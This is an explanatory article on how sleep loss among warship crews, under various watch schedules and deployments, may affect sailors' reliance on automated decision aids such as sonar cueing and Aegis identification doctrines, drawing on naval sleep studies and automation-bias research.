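# Crew fatigue at sea and deference to automated decision aids

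## Watches, fatigue and decision aids on a warship

Crew fatigue at sea is the loss of alertness and performance that follows when sailors sleep too little, sleep at the wrong hours or work too long without a break. Deference to a decision aid means accepting an automated system's cue, identification, diagnosis or recommended action with little or no checking, or despite one's own contrary evidence. Sleep researchers study fatigue mostly separately from the psychologists who study deference to automation. Both problems arise on warships, where crews work for weeks on short, broken sleep and rely on machines to search sonar images, sort radar contacts and recommend when to fire. Mistakes can be lethal. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter by mistake.

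### How a crew divides its day

A ship under way needs people at all hours on the bridge and in the engine control room, the sonar room and the combat information centre (CIC), where the crew combines sensor data, identifies contacts and directs weapons. A period of duty at any of these stations is called a watch. The crew splits into sections that take turns, and the watch schedule (the "watchbill" in the U.S. Navy) sets the hours on and off, so 3/9 means three hours on watch and nine off. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), an audit by the U.S. Congress's watchdog agency, surveyed the officers who run three critical watches: the officer of the deck, responsible for navigation and the ship's safety; the tactical action officer, in charge of the combat systems; and the engineering officer of the watch, in charge of propulsion.

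The number of watch sections determines how long each sailor stands watch: twelve hours a day with two sections, eight with three and six with four. A fourth section gives sailors more rest but requires four qualified people for every station. GAO found that by September 2020 the surface fleet was sailing with 15 percent fewer enlisted sailors than it needed according to its own workload studies.

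The length of the cycle also matters. On 3/9, a section might stand watch from midnight to 03:00 and noon to 15:00 every day. The 5/15 schedule also uses four sections, but its cycle lasts 20 hours, so each watch starts four hours earlier by the clock than the last, at midnight, then 20:00, then 16:00. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Get the Edge*, a guide for officers who draw up these schedules, compares the effect to jet lag and estimates that the body needs about a day to adjust to each hour of change. By that estimate, a sailor on 5/15 needs about four days to adjust to each four-hour change, but the next change comes after 20 hours.

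Watch duty is also the smaller part of a sailor's work. In a 2020 Navy survey that GAO cites, sailors spent 20 percent of their waking time on watch duties, 22 percent on their own department's work, 14 percent in meetings and 13 percent on individual training. They slept an average of 5.4 hours a day, so they spent a little under four hours on watch and about nine on the other three activities. The survey drew over 10,000 responses but was not a random sample. Respondents named workload, meetings and drills as the three main obstacles to sleep.

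A long exercise adds to fatigue. Drills call up people who have just come off a night watch, machinery breaks at any hour, and the ship may refuel from another vessel in the middle of the night. A sailor who leaves the midnight watch at 03:00 and is asleep by 03:30 gets six hours of sleep only if nothing wakes them before 09:30. Some jobs also require long days. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes operators who search sonar images for threats on the seabed after first going out on the water to launch and monitor the unmanned vehicles that collect the data. The U.S. Navy revised its fatigue policy in December 2020 partly to make ships plan work and watches as one schedule. Even a good schedule does not guarantee enough sleep. Sailors in the surface force averaged 5.25 hours, according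 to a Navy assessment cited by GAO.

### Three kinds of fatigue

Total sleep deprivation means staying awake through at least one whole night. Sleep restriction means sleeping too little night after night, which is the usual condition at sea. Time-on-task fatigue is the decline caused by long continuous work, even in people who have slept enough. Researchers can produce total sleep deprivation in a day and time-on-task fatigue in an afternoon, but sleep restriction takes a week or more of controlled or recorded nights, so it costs more to study. Findings about one kind of fatigue may not apply to another.

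*Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* (Belhout, Poudevigne and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 volunteers who slept about six hours on weeknights in their ordinary lives with 10 who slept nearly seven and a half. In a 30-minute reaction test on Friday mornings, the short sleepers started level with the others but had slowed markedly by the last ten minutes, while the well-slept group held steady. On Mondays, after a weekend of longer sleep, the groups did not differ. The groups were small, and the volunteers were civilians who chose their own hours. But if the pattern holds for sailors, one could pass a quick test at the start of a watch and be struggling two hours later.

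### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most accounts of alertness start from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Process S is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is the daily body clock, which promotes wakefulness at some hours and sleep at others, however long the person has been awake. In *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) recalls one of the experiments behind the model. Animals that had lost sleep and could make it up only during their normally active hours recovered in two stages, because the body clock was promoting wakefulness when they needed sleep.

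The version of the model from 1984 gives sleep pressure a definite shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, with t in hours and S₀ the starting level:

- awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) · e^(−t/18.2)
- asleep: S = S₀ · e^(−t/4.2)

Each further hour awake adds a little less sleep pressure than the one before, and each further hour of sleep removes a little less. Someone who regularly sleeps eight hours in every 24 wakes at about 0.09 and goes to bed at about 0.62. With five hours of sleep, the figures are 0.22 and 0.73, so the short sleeper starts each day with more than twice the pressure. The model uses a time constant of 4.2 hours for the fall in pressure during sleep, but Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews forty years of experiments and reports later estimates of 2.2 hours or less. At 2.2 hours, the five-hour sleeper wakes at only 0.07. Dijk judges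 that the core of the model has survived but several of its quantities have not, and that the two processes interact continuously instead of simply adding up.

The original model placed the body clock's strongest push towards wakefulness in the afternoon, but Dijk shows that it comes in the evening. This matters for watchkeeping because time off watch gives sailors rest only if they can sleep then. A sailor who turns in at 19:00 before a midnight watch is trying to sleep at about the worst time of day. If that sailor can't sleep, the watch begins after seventeen hours awake, just as the clock's push towards wakefulness fades.

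### How researchers measure fatigue

The standard test of how fatigue affects attention is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT). A person watches a rectangle on a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a running millisecond counter appears, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. In the usual scoring, described in *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, a response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse, and one slower than three seconds almost always means that the eyes were shut. The test is deliberately dull so that it measures sustained attention. According to the review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, sustained attention is among the abilities most sensitive to lost sleep and suffers after a single night awake. The PVT does not measure how well a person weighs evidence.

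Actigraphy estimates sleep from movement that a wrist-worn sensor records. In *The Sleep Regularity Index*, Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues (2025) used it to record the movement of sailors from four American warships minute by minute, with sleep diaries to help mark where each sleep began and ended. The method suits a ship because it takes almost no effort from the crew. But because it infers sleep from stillness, it can count a sailor lying awake in a bunk as asleep.

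Software can turn such records into a predicted alertness score. The most common model in military work is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness). *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* notes that it is based on the two-process model and began as a tool for the U.S. Army and Air Force. Smith and colleagues used it to convert wrist-sensor data into scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where a score below 70 signals a high risk of fatigue-related error. The model predicts the score from sleep history and time of day, without testing the sailor. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* points out that such models are based on group averages and ignore individual differences and the task being done. Among Brazilian airline crews, *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* found that the model's score fell only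 from about 98 to 94 percent as self-rated fatigue rose from the bottom of its scale to the top.

### What decision aids do aboard

The degree of automation is how much of a task the system does. At the low end, an aid only highlights information. The sonar aid that Smith and colleagues studied draws a dashed circle round any object on the seabed image that might be a target, and the operator clicks "Accept" or "Reject". The circle comes with no explanation, so operators can learn how good the aid is only by using it.

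Aegis, the U.S. Navy's main air-defence system, covers most of the remaining levels of automation. Its radars follow each contact as a "track". The crew can identify every track by hand from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They can also hand over parts of the job to preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes these modes, which are listed below with the sonar aid, from least to most automated.

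| Aid | What the system does | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar cueing | Circles possible targets | Judges each circle and searches the rest of the image |
| IFF and identification doctrines | Send the IFF query; label a track friend, unknown or hostile | Checks the label and decides what to do |
| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders the missile launch by hand |
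| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires on threats that meet preset limits | Can halt the engagement |

Even in a mode that requires a person to confirm an engagement, the system may really be making the decision. The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system, which has a very similar set of modes, shot down two coalition aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had misidentified.

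### The vocabulary of error

Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A CIC operator who sees the label "hostile" and stops checking the track's height and speed is showing this bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the research programme that did much to define the subject, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong, as when a sonar operator accepts a circle the aid has drawn round a rock. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not announce it. Aegis could plausibly cause an omission error, because its Drop-Track doctrine removes presumed clutter from the display. If it ever removed a real aircraft, an operator relying on the screen would see no sign of it.

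Rested people readily make both errors when they have an aid. Skitka had 80 students run a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that was right on 88 of the 100 events. She told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On six events that the aid failed to announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without one. On six others, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the aided group did better over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. Fatigue played no part in the design.

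Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. For example, a CIC operator busy with radio calls might check the automatic identifications every ten minutes when their record of errors calls for every two. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that complacency appears mainly when other tasks, like the radio calls here, compete for attention. They add that turning attention away from a very reliable aid can be rational. Checking less is therefore a fault only if it falls below some standard of how much checking the aid needs.

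Misuse is accepting an aid's wrong outputs, and disuse is rejecting its correct ones. Smith and colleagues measure both as percentages. An operator who accepts three of ten false sonar cues has a misuse rate of 30 percent, and one who rejects two of twenty correct cues has a disuse rate of 10 percent. The usual naval example of disuse is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The example fits only loosely, because the crew seem to have misread the output under extreme stress rather than considered and rejected it.

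### What counts as deference

Deference covers three behaviours that researchers can measure separately.

- **Checking less.** Eye-tracking, or a log of which displays an operator opens, shows how often people look at independent information before they accept or reject what the aid offers.
- **Agreeing with wrong advice.** The misuse percentage and the count of commission errors capture this.
- **Failing to take over when the aid fails.** The evidence is omission errors, and the time that passes before someone notices the failure and acts.

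How much an operator checks, whether they follow the aid and whether harm results can each change without the others. An operator may check the gauges, see that they contradict the aid and follow the aid anyway, a possibility Skitka set out to test. Another may check very little and come to no harm because the aid happens to be right all night. Trust is a separate measure because questionnaires record how people feel about an aid, which may not match how they act.

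The question is whether fatigue increases any of the three. A count of tired people's mistakes alone is not enough to answer it, because tired people make more mistakes even without an aid. Comparing misuse with disuse helps separate carelessness from deference. If lost sleep only makes operators careless, both should rise, because they will accept more wrong cues and reject more right ones. If it makes them defer to the aid, misuse should rise while disuse stays level or falls.

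## Sleep and alertness measured and reported at sea

Sailors on American warships sleep about six and a half hours a day according to wrist sensors, and a little over five according to their own survey responses. Both figures are below the seven hours recommended for adults, so crews at sea are almost certainly short of sleep. The size of the shortfall, the watch schedule's contribution to it, and the effect on alertness are less clear. The studies of these questions measured sleep, reaction time, working hours and mood, but none recorded how sailors responded to a sonar cue or an automatic identification. They therefore show how tired the users of decision aids are likely to be, but not how tiredness affects their use of the aids.

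### The arithmetic of watch schedules

A sailor stands watch at the same hours every day only if the schedule's cycle divides evenly into 24 hours. The 12-hour cycles of 3/9 and 6/6 do, but the 20-hour cycle of 5/15 does not. A sailor on 5/15 who starts at 00:00 on Monday is back on watch at 20:00 that day, 16:00 on Tuesday, 12:00 on Wednesday, 08:00 on Thursday and 04:00 on Friday, then at 00:00 again on Saturday. The six watches from Monday to Friday total 30 hours, or six hours a day, the same as on 3/9.

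Any schedule returns to the same clock times after the smallest number of hours divisible by both its cycle length and 24, which is 120 hours for a 20-hour cycle and 72 for an 18-hour one.

| Schedule | Sections | Hours on watch per day | Start times | Pattern repeats after | Longest break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 4 | 6 | Fixed, two a day | 1 day | 9 hours |
| 6/18 | 4 | 6 | Fixed, one a day | 1 day | 18 hours |
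| 5/15 | 4 | 6 | 4 hours earlier each watch | 5 days | 15 hours |
| 4/8 | 3 | 8 | Fixed, two a day | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 8/16 | 3 | 8 | Fixed, one a day | 1 day | 16 hours |
| 6/12 | 3 | 8 | 6 hours earlier each watch | 3 days | 12 hours |
| 5/10 | 3 | 8 | 9 hours earlier each watch | 5 days | 10 hours |
| 6/6 | 2 | 12 | Fixed, two a day | 1 day | 6 hours |

Fixed watch hours do not by themselves ensure enough sleep. On 6/6 (six hours on, six off), crew must also eat, wash and do any other work during each break, so no single sleep can last six hours, and anyone who wants seven must sleep twice. Those on watch from midnight to 06:00 and from noon to 18:00 have to sleep in the morning and evening, when the body clock makes sleep most difficult. The nine-hour break on 3/9 is in principle long enough for a full night's sleep, but other work on the ship also has to be done in those hours.

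### Two schedules on one destroyer

The most detailed comparison of the 3/9 and 6/6 watch schedules comes from the destroyer USS Jason Dunham, on deployment near the Persian Gulf in December 2012. For *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers*, Shattuck and Matsangas (2014) gave volunteers wrist sensors, had them log their activities in half-hour blocks, and asked them to take a short reaction test before and after each watch. Of the 122 volunteers, 41 stood 3/9 and 11 stood 6/6. The sleep records cover 11 days.

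Sailors on 3/9 slept an average of 6.46 hours a day and those on 6/6 slept 5.89, a difference of 34 minutes that grows to 46 when sleep on watch is excluded. The sensor data indicated that ten of the 41 sailors on 3/9 and five of the 11 on 6/6 dozed during a watch at least once, and that most of the naps on 6/6 fell between midnight and 06:00. Nobody recorded these naps in the log, probably because admitting to sleeping on watch could get a sailor in trouble. Sitting still at a console can look like sleep in the sensor data, but Shattuck and Matsangas counted only clear and distinct drops in movement.

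The activity logs help explain why the sleep difference is so small. Sailors on 6/6 stood about 90 hours of watch a week and those on 3/9 about 49. According to the logs, about 22 of the 41 hours saved went to other duties, about 12 to personal time, and only four or so to sleep. Sailors on 3/9 still worked 85 hours a week in total, compared with 105 on 6/6. The Navy's staffing model assumes 81, along with eight hours of sleep a night. An earlier Naval Postgraduate School thesis that the two researchers cite found 85 percent of its sailors working more than the model allows.

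Sailors on the 3/9 watch schedule logged about three and a half hours of personal time a day, and Shattuck and Matsangas wonder why they did not spend more of it asleep. They suggest that people who live for months without privacy or weekends also need company. If so, crews given a better schedule will spend only part of the added free time sleeping.

A second result also suggests that sleep can't be inferred from the schedule alone. Among sailors on 3/9, the two sections with a watch between midnight and 06:00 slept 6.82 hours a day, while the two without one slept 6.24, even though each had a nine-hour break at night. The report gives no firm explanation.

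The reaction test was a three-minute version of the PVT, built into the wrist sensor. Average reaction time was 323 milliseconds on 3/9 and 372 on 6/6, and responses of half a second or slower made up 7.5 and 11.9 percent of the total. None of the averages differed significantly, and with 11 people in one group, differences of this size could easily be chance. Individual averages, however, varied about twice as much on 6/6. Shattuck and Matsangas report significantly greater variability on 11 of 13 measures, although only nine of the p-values they print are below the usual 0.05. They connect this variability with the moment-to-moment wavering of attention typical of tired people. But they had first averaged each person's results, so the figures show that sailors on 6/6 differed more from one another, not that each person's attention wavered more. Some sailors seem to have coped well and others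 badly, which would matter to a captain, who needs every console manned by someone alert.

Sailors were not assigned to schedules at random, and everyone on 6/6 came from the same department, so the job could explain some of the contrast. The test also lasted only three minutes. In the study of short sleepers by Belhout and colleagues, the slowing appeared only in the last ten minutes of a half-hour test, so a three-minute test would miss it. The researchers also discarded the sensor data from after 15 December, when the ship ran fast through rough seas and its motion made the readings unusable. The record therefore lacks sleep in heavy weather, which was probably some of the worst of the deployment.

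Tests of anything beyond simple reactions are rarer aboard ship. *The Effects of Individual Characteristics of the Naval Personnel on Sleepiness* describes one attempt on a Finnish missile boat, where 18 participants spent a week on each of two watch systems. They rated their sleepiness and took tests of memory and of holding back an automatic response. Older and longer-serving crew members were sleepier and more stressed, and fitter ones less so. Older crew members on a small boat presumably also have higher rank and more responsibility, so the study cannot show which of these tires people. Holding back an automatic response is arguably closer to checking an aid's advice than pressing a button quickly is, but it is still quite different from deciding whether a contact labelled hostile really is hostile.

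### Fixed hours and moving hours

Sailors on 3/9 and 5/15 differ much more in when they sleep than in how long. Guzzetti and colleagues analysed about a week of sensor data from each of 218 sailors on the four ships, recorded in June 2017 near the start of the ships' time under way. The table shows the five groups large enough to compare. On the 7/5/5/7 schedule, which has two sections and fixed hours, a sailor works seven hours, rests five, works five and rests seven.

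| Group | Sailors | Average sleep per day | Typical single sleep | Regularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers, no watches | 42 | 6.96 hours | 6.2 hours | 75 |
| 6/18 | 13 | 7.01 hours | 4.9 hours | 70 |
| 3/9 | 70 | 6.56 hours | 3.9 hours | 72 |
| 7/5/5/7 | 16 | 6.81 hours | 3.4 hours | 66 |
| 5/15 | 57 | 6.91 hours | 4.7 hours | 43 |

The regularity score measures how often a person is in the same state, asleep or awake, at times 24 hours apart. A perfect match scores 100, a match half the time scores 0, and no match at all scores −100. The typical score of 72 on 3/9 therefore means that a sailor's state matched from one day to the next about 86 percent of the time. On 5/15 the figure was about 72 percent. This drop is larger than it may sound, because people are awake most of the time and would often match by chance. Someone who slept 6.9 hours a day at random times would still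 match 59 percent of the time and score 18. The typical score on 5/15 was more than halfway from the 3/9 score to that chance level.

Total sleep, however, did not differ significantly between the watch groups, and the 5/15 group averaged slightly more. Their 15-hour breaks allowed longer single sleeps, while nearly everyone on 3/9 split their sleep. Hours slept alone would give a commander no reason to prefer 3/9.

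Whether regular sleep is worth more than unbroken sleep depends on how regularity affects alertness, and the evidence on that is limited. Guzzetti and colleagues cite work suggesting that irregular sleep may harm performance more than short sleep, but they analysed only sleep. Shattuck and Matsangas summarise a 2012 thesis by Yokeley, who tested the same destroyer crew members on both schedules. Their sleep did not differ significantly, but their reaction times were steadier on 3/9. Because each person was compared with themselves, this is better evidence on alertness than the contrast between 3/9 and 6/6, although it comes from a simple reaction test.

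The day workers stood no watches and could sleep every night, yet they averaged just under seven hours of sleep, only 24 minutes more than sailors on 3/9. Most of the sleep shortfall on those ships must have come from something other than the watch schedule.

### Submarines and bridge simulators

The longest-running departure from a 24-hour day was on submarines. Shattuck and Matsangas recount that American submarine crews adopted the 6/12 schedule, six hours on watch and twelve off, after a 1969 Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Their day lasted 18 hours, so they stood four watches every three days, each six hours earlier by the clock than the one before. The obvious alternative for a crew divided into three sections is 8/16, which has the same eight hours of watch a day but at a fixed time.

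Returning to a 24-hour day does not seem to give submariners more sleep. Guzzetti and colleagues cite a study at sea in which submariners on 8/16 averaged 6.62 hours a day, about the same as on 6/12. An earlier trial that replaced 6/12 with six-hour watches whose times changed only every third day also produced no extra sleep. The case for a 24-hour day on submarines therefore has to rest on the timing of sleep, as it does on surface ships. Canadian researchers compared four schedules using fatigue-modelling software, and the 6/6 schedule that Canadian submarines were using had the worst predicted results. The predictions came from sleep theory, and nobody tested the crews.

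Submarine patrols can also show whether fatigue builds up over weeks of isolation. *Sleeping under the Ocean* reports sleep recordings from French sailors aboard a nuclear missile submarine on days 21 and 51 of a patrol. In the 19 men with complete records, sleep quality and the time they took to fall asleep barely changed. Their average daytime sleepiness score rose from 8.9 to 10.6, on a scale where anything over 10 counts as excessive. The increase was not statistically significant, but a study of 19 men could easily have missed a real one.

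Researchers can rarely watch people closely on duty at sea, so Project Horizon, an EU-backed study of merchant seafarers, ran week-long voyages in linked simulators of a ship's bridge, engine room and cargo controls. It tested watch schedules of six hours on and six off (6/6) and four hours on and eight off (4/8). *Fatigue and Performance in Bridge and Engine Control Room Watchkeeping* describes ten simulated 6/6 voyages with 40 qualified seafarers and reports a significant effect of the schedule on fatigue and performance. InterManager's *Six Hours On, Six Hours Off Watch Roster Is ‘Most Tiring’* (2012) reports that 6/6 was the most tiring schedule and that some participants in all four watchkeeping groups fell fully asleep on duty, mainly during the night and early-morning watches.

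Trained officers fell asleep on both 4/8 and 6/6 watches, even though they knew researchers were observing them. A simulator poses no real danger, which may make dozing easier, but it also leaves out the drills, breakdowns and bad weather that deprive a real crew of sleep. *Sleep, sleepiness, and neurobehavioral performance while on watch* (2013), part of the same project, reintroduced some of that disruption. In it, 30 bridge officers on 4/8 lost a single rest period to simulated overtime, so they worked 16 hours in a row, with eight hours of extra work between two four-hour watches. On a warship, a refuelling or a long drill at the wrong time has the same effect on a schedule that otherwise looks reasonable.

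### Deployments and one exercise

Researchers have measured sleep and alertness on warships mostly during deployments or ordinary time under way. They have much less data from long exercises, in which drills and mock attacks fill every hour.

The one clear case is a four-day surge in July 1997, when the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz launched 771 strike sorties during a larger exercise. *An analysis of warfighter sleep, fatigue, and performance on the USS Nimitz* (Kerno, 2014) reviews the results from 193 participants, who reported how long they had slept and how well they thought they were working. People who slept more rated themselves higher, and three hours seemed to be the least anyone could sleep and still rate their work satisfactory. The crews who ran the catapults and arresting gear slept least and rated themselves much lower.

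Self-ratings by exhausted people deserve suspicion, as Kerno points out. In the same exercise, an instrument that measures the eye's involuntary response to light flagged some participants as high risk. Most of them were older and had slept less, but they did not report any serious decline in their own work or state of mind. The ship's commanding officer and one of the squadron commanders slept least. If tired people cannot tell that they are impaired, they will not know when to take extra care, whether or not they are using a decision aid.

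Kerno's own study took place on the same carrier in 2013, during a deployment to the Middle East. He mailed wrist sensors to the ship, and its senior medical officer handed them out. Thirty-two volunteers wore them for 14 nights. Kerno found moderate to severe sleep debt and high daytime sleepiness. When he ran the sleep records through the SAFTE fatigue model, it often predicted poor performance on watch. The volunteers were a small sample of a crew of thousands, and averages hide large differences between jobs. On another carrier, USS John C. Stennis, the crew spent four days in February 2002 flying combat missions by night and sleeping by day. Among the 33 sailors who wore sensors, those who worked on deck slept less and in shorter stretches than those who worked below. One suggested reason is that daylight at the end of the shift held back the hormone that prepares the body for sleep.

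The longest continuous record is in *A 6-month assessment of sleep during naval deployment* (Shattuck and Matsangas, 2015), which tracked one man, the 39-year-old commanding officer of a destroyer, for about 160 days. He slept 5.2 hours a day and spent six in bed. He slept more than eight hours on three days and less than four on 27. His modeled effectiveness was below 70 on a 100-point scale for 15 percent of his waking time, or nearly three hours a day on average. According to the software's conversion table, which Kerno reproduces, a score of 70 matches someone who has been awake for 21 hours. Such a person reacts 43 percent more slowly than when rested, is about five times as likely to miss something, and is roughly as impaired as a driver at the 0.08 percent alcohol limit.

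That comparison is a model's prediction, and nobody tested the captain's reactions or judgement. The sleep figures are more solid, and they matter because he commanded the ship. A watch schedule protects the people who stand watches, but it does little for the captain because any section may wake him.

For *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues gave sleep-tracking rings to 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers. The ships deployed in 2024 and 2025 with two carrier groups, one for five months and the other for eleven. About 27 percent of the sailors supplied data for more than three quarters of the nights, and 34 percent supplied data for less than a quarter. Sailors who didn't wear the ring most often cited worries about safety. Some rings also broke or ran out of charge, and the researchers received data only when sailors opened an app while the ship had a satellite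 connection.

Gaps like these can make the crew look better rested than it is, if the busiest people stop wearing a ring or the busiest weeks go missing. Sailors' own answers suggest that long deployments wear people down. They reported more anxiety as the months passed, and worse mental and physical health than before they left. Several captains had ideas for using the sleep reports. One had cleared all routine meetings and events from the two days before and after each passage through dangerous waters, which suggests that much of what keeps sailors awake is optional.

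### What sailors and officers report

Surveys cover far more people than sensors do. *Snoozing While Cruising* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Sleep Research*, reports on the largest recent survey, using answers gathered from nearly 16,000 sailors between 2021 and 2024. According to Military Times, sailors had 5.7 hours a day available for sleep while under way, slept 5.4 hours, and said they needed 7.7 to feel rested. The survey left out aircraft carriers.

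By their own account, sailors slept for about 95 percent of the time they had for sleep, which suggests that they lacked the opportunity to sleep more. But in the logs from USS Jason Dunham, crew members on the 3/9 watch schedule had hours of personal time to spare. Perhaps sailors who answer a survey do not count a free hour at 16:00 as a chance to sleep. Adding a fourth watch section would help only sailors who do see such free hours as a chance to sleep.

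The paper is mainly about naps. Sailors napped on about one and a half days a week on average. Those who napped more often were less likely to report high stress or trouble functioning, up to a point, but those who napped on five or more days a week were more likely to report an above-average number of days of poor mental health.

The most junior sailors napped most, on more than two days a week, and reported the least job stress, while officers and senior enlisted sailors napped least and reported the most. Rank could produce this pattern even if naps had no effect on stress, since an officer with a full day of meetings has both more stress and less time to nap. Comparing types of ship is also inconclusive. Crews of minehunting vessels had the highest stress and the fewest naps, as expected if naps reduce stress, but they also had the smallest shortfall of sleep. Laboratory studies show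 that naps restore some alertness, and they are better evidence for napping than this survey.

Anne Germain, who co-wrote the paper, is the founder and chief executive of Noctem Health, a company that treats insomnia. Her co-author Dale Russell is a former director of research for the Navy's surface forces, and they did the work on the Navy's behalf. These ties are a reason for extra care with the conclusion that small, targeted sleep interventions are what ships need. They do not make the figures wrong, and the average of 5.4 hours agrees with earlier Navy surveys.

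*Steps toward developing a comprehensive fatigue monitoring and mitigation solution* (LaGoy, Kubala and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 154 officers. The survey defined fatigue strictly, as the point where alertness becomes unreliable and the risk of failure or injury rises. Of the officers, 23 percent said they were often fatigued in this sense, and 54 percent said they often saw it in others.

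The gap between 23 and 54 percent has two plausible causes. An officer works with dozens of people and needs to notice only a few exhausted ones to answer yes, and officers may also underrate their own fatigue, as the people flagged by the eye test on USS Nimitz seem to have done. The survey cannot separate these causes. In the survey, the odds of frequent fatigue were about three times as high for officers on destroyers and on littoral combat ships (small ships with small crews) as for those on large amphibious ships. Destroyer officers were also much more likely to blame last-minute schedule changes.

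To detect fatigue, officers in the study mostly relied on crew members reporting it (69 percent), seeing someone fall asleep (65 percent), or noticing signs such as slurred speech and slumped posture (55 percent). Only 18 percent used sleep data, and 14 percent tested alertness. A sonar operator who is awake and upright but has begun to accept cues without checking them would show none of the usual signs. When officers did recognise fatigue, most felt they could do little about it, saying they had few workable options or were too busy. Nearly half said they had no clear threshold for acting.

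*When Sleep Becomes Strategy* reports that GAO found that the Navy, like the Defense Department as a whole, has guidance on fatigue but has not fully settled who leads the effort. It remains unclear who enforces the rest rules and who checks that ships follow them. Fatigue had already come up in the investigations of two fatal collisions in 2017, and CIMSEC, a forum for naval writers, notes that it came up again after a third collision in 2025.

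Life at sea may not fully explain why sailors are tired. *Sleep health among US Navy afloat versus ashore personnel* (2024) compared people who had recently served on ships with people who had recently served on land. Their sleep was similar on most measures, including fatigue, and differed only in how common short sleep was. Those ashore were in worse physical health, probably because a navy tends to keep its injured and sick on land. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a healthier group ought to sleep better, and the similarity could therefore hide a harmful effect of sea duty.

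### Five hours or six and a half

Sleep times from surveys and sensors differ by more than an hour. LaGoy and colleagues cite one earlier study of each kind on American warships, with averages of 5.26 hours by questionnaire and 6.60 by sensor. The difference is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

Sensors probably overestimate sleep, because they count some quiet wakefulness as sleep. People also misjudge their own sleep. The submariners in *Sleeping under the Ocean* thought they took more than half an hour to fall asleep, but recordings showed about 11 minutes. However, sailors can report their sleep quite accurately if they write it down every day. On USS Jason Dunham, the logs implied 6.7 hours on the 3/9 watch schedule and 6.0 on the 6/6, within about a quarter of an hour of the sensors. The two records were not fully independent, since the researchers used the logs to help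 mark when each sleep began and ended. Still, they suggest that much of the gap between reported and measured sleep arises when people sum up weeks of broken sleep in a single number. On the four ships that Guzzetti and colleagues studied, 86 percent of sailors slept more than once on some days. When asked how long they sleep, many may count only their main sleep.

Sensor studies and surveys also draw different samples. Sensor studies need captains who welcome researchers and sailors willing to wear a device, and such ships may be better run than most. Survey samples depend on who responds. Russell (2021) invited surface sailors by email, and exhausted sailors may have been more likely to respond because the survey was about sleep, or less likely because they were too tired.

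The true average probably lies between the reported and sensor-measured figures, perhaps closer to the sensor measurements. For deference, the kind of sleep loss matters more than the exact figure. A typical watchkeeper sleeps between five and six and a half hours a day for months, often in two periods and sometimes at changing hours. A single sleepless night in a laboratory does not reproduce this pattern.

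## Why theory predicts both more and less checking

A watchkeeper who has slept five or six hours a day for weeks still has to decide whether to check each label an aid gives a contact. Tired people avoid effort, and checking takes effort, so fatigue might lead the watchkeeper to check less. But people who know they are tired also try harder at the work that matters most to them, so a watchkeeper who puts correct identification first might check more. Both arguments have some experimental support.

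### Checking as effort

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied aids using AutoCAMS, a simulator in which one person supervises the life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. The readings that would confirm or contradict it stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each appears for ten seconds. The operator needs two to four readings to verify most diagnoses but can accept one without opening any. In a CIC, checking the label "hostile" could mean calling up the track's height and speed, looking at its electronic emissions and asking a colleague over the headset while other contacts wait.

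If fatigue makes the same work feel harder, and people weigh the effort of a check against what they expect it to catch, tired operators should skip checks they would make when rested.

Work may feel harder after short sleep. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures*, people who had slept less than seven hours the previous night rated a task as more demanding than others did, although they did not clearly perform worse. The difference in ratings was weak, and the researchers had not corrected the comparison for multiple testing. The study also does not show that people would cut corners to avoid the extra strain.

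People seem to check more when they expect to find more errors. In earlier AutoCAMS experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, participants who had never seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses less than those who had. In their own experiments, a failure of the aid changed behaviour more than a run of correct advice. An operator whose aid has been right all week therefore has little reason to check it, even before fatigue makes checking more of an effort.

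### Protecting the main task

The case for more checking comes from the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes it as having two levels of control. The lower level normally handles well-practised work with little effort. When an "effort monitor" detects that demands exceed what this level can handle, a higher, supervisory level takes over and can mobilise extra effort to protect the main task. Because effort is limited, this leads to what Hockey called latent decrements. People do worse at side tasks, their attention narrows, and they resort to mental shortcuts. A tired sonar operator might find as many targets as usual but write up the log late and miss a message on the headset.

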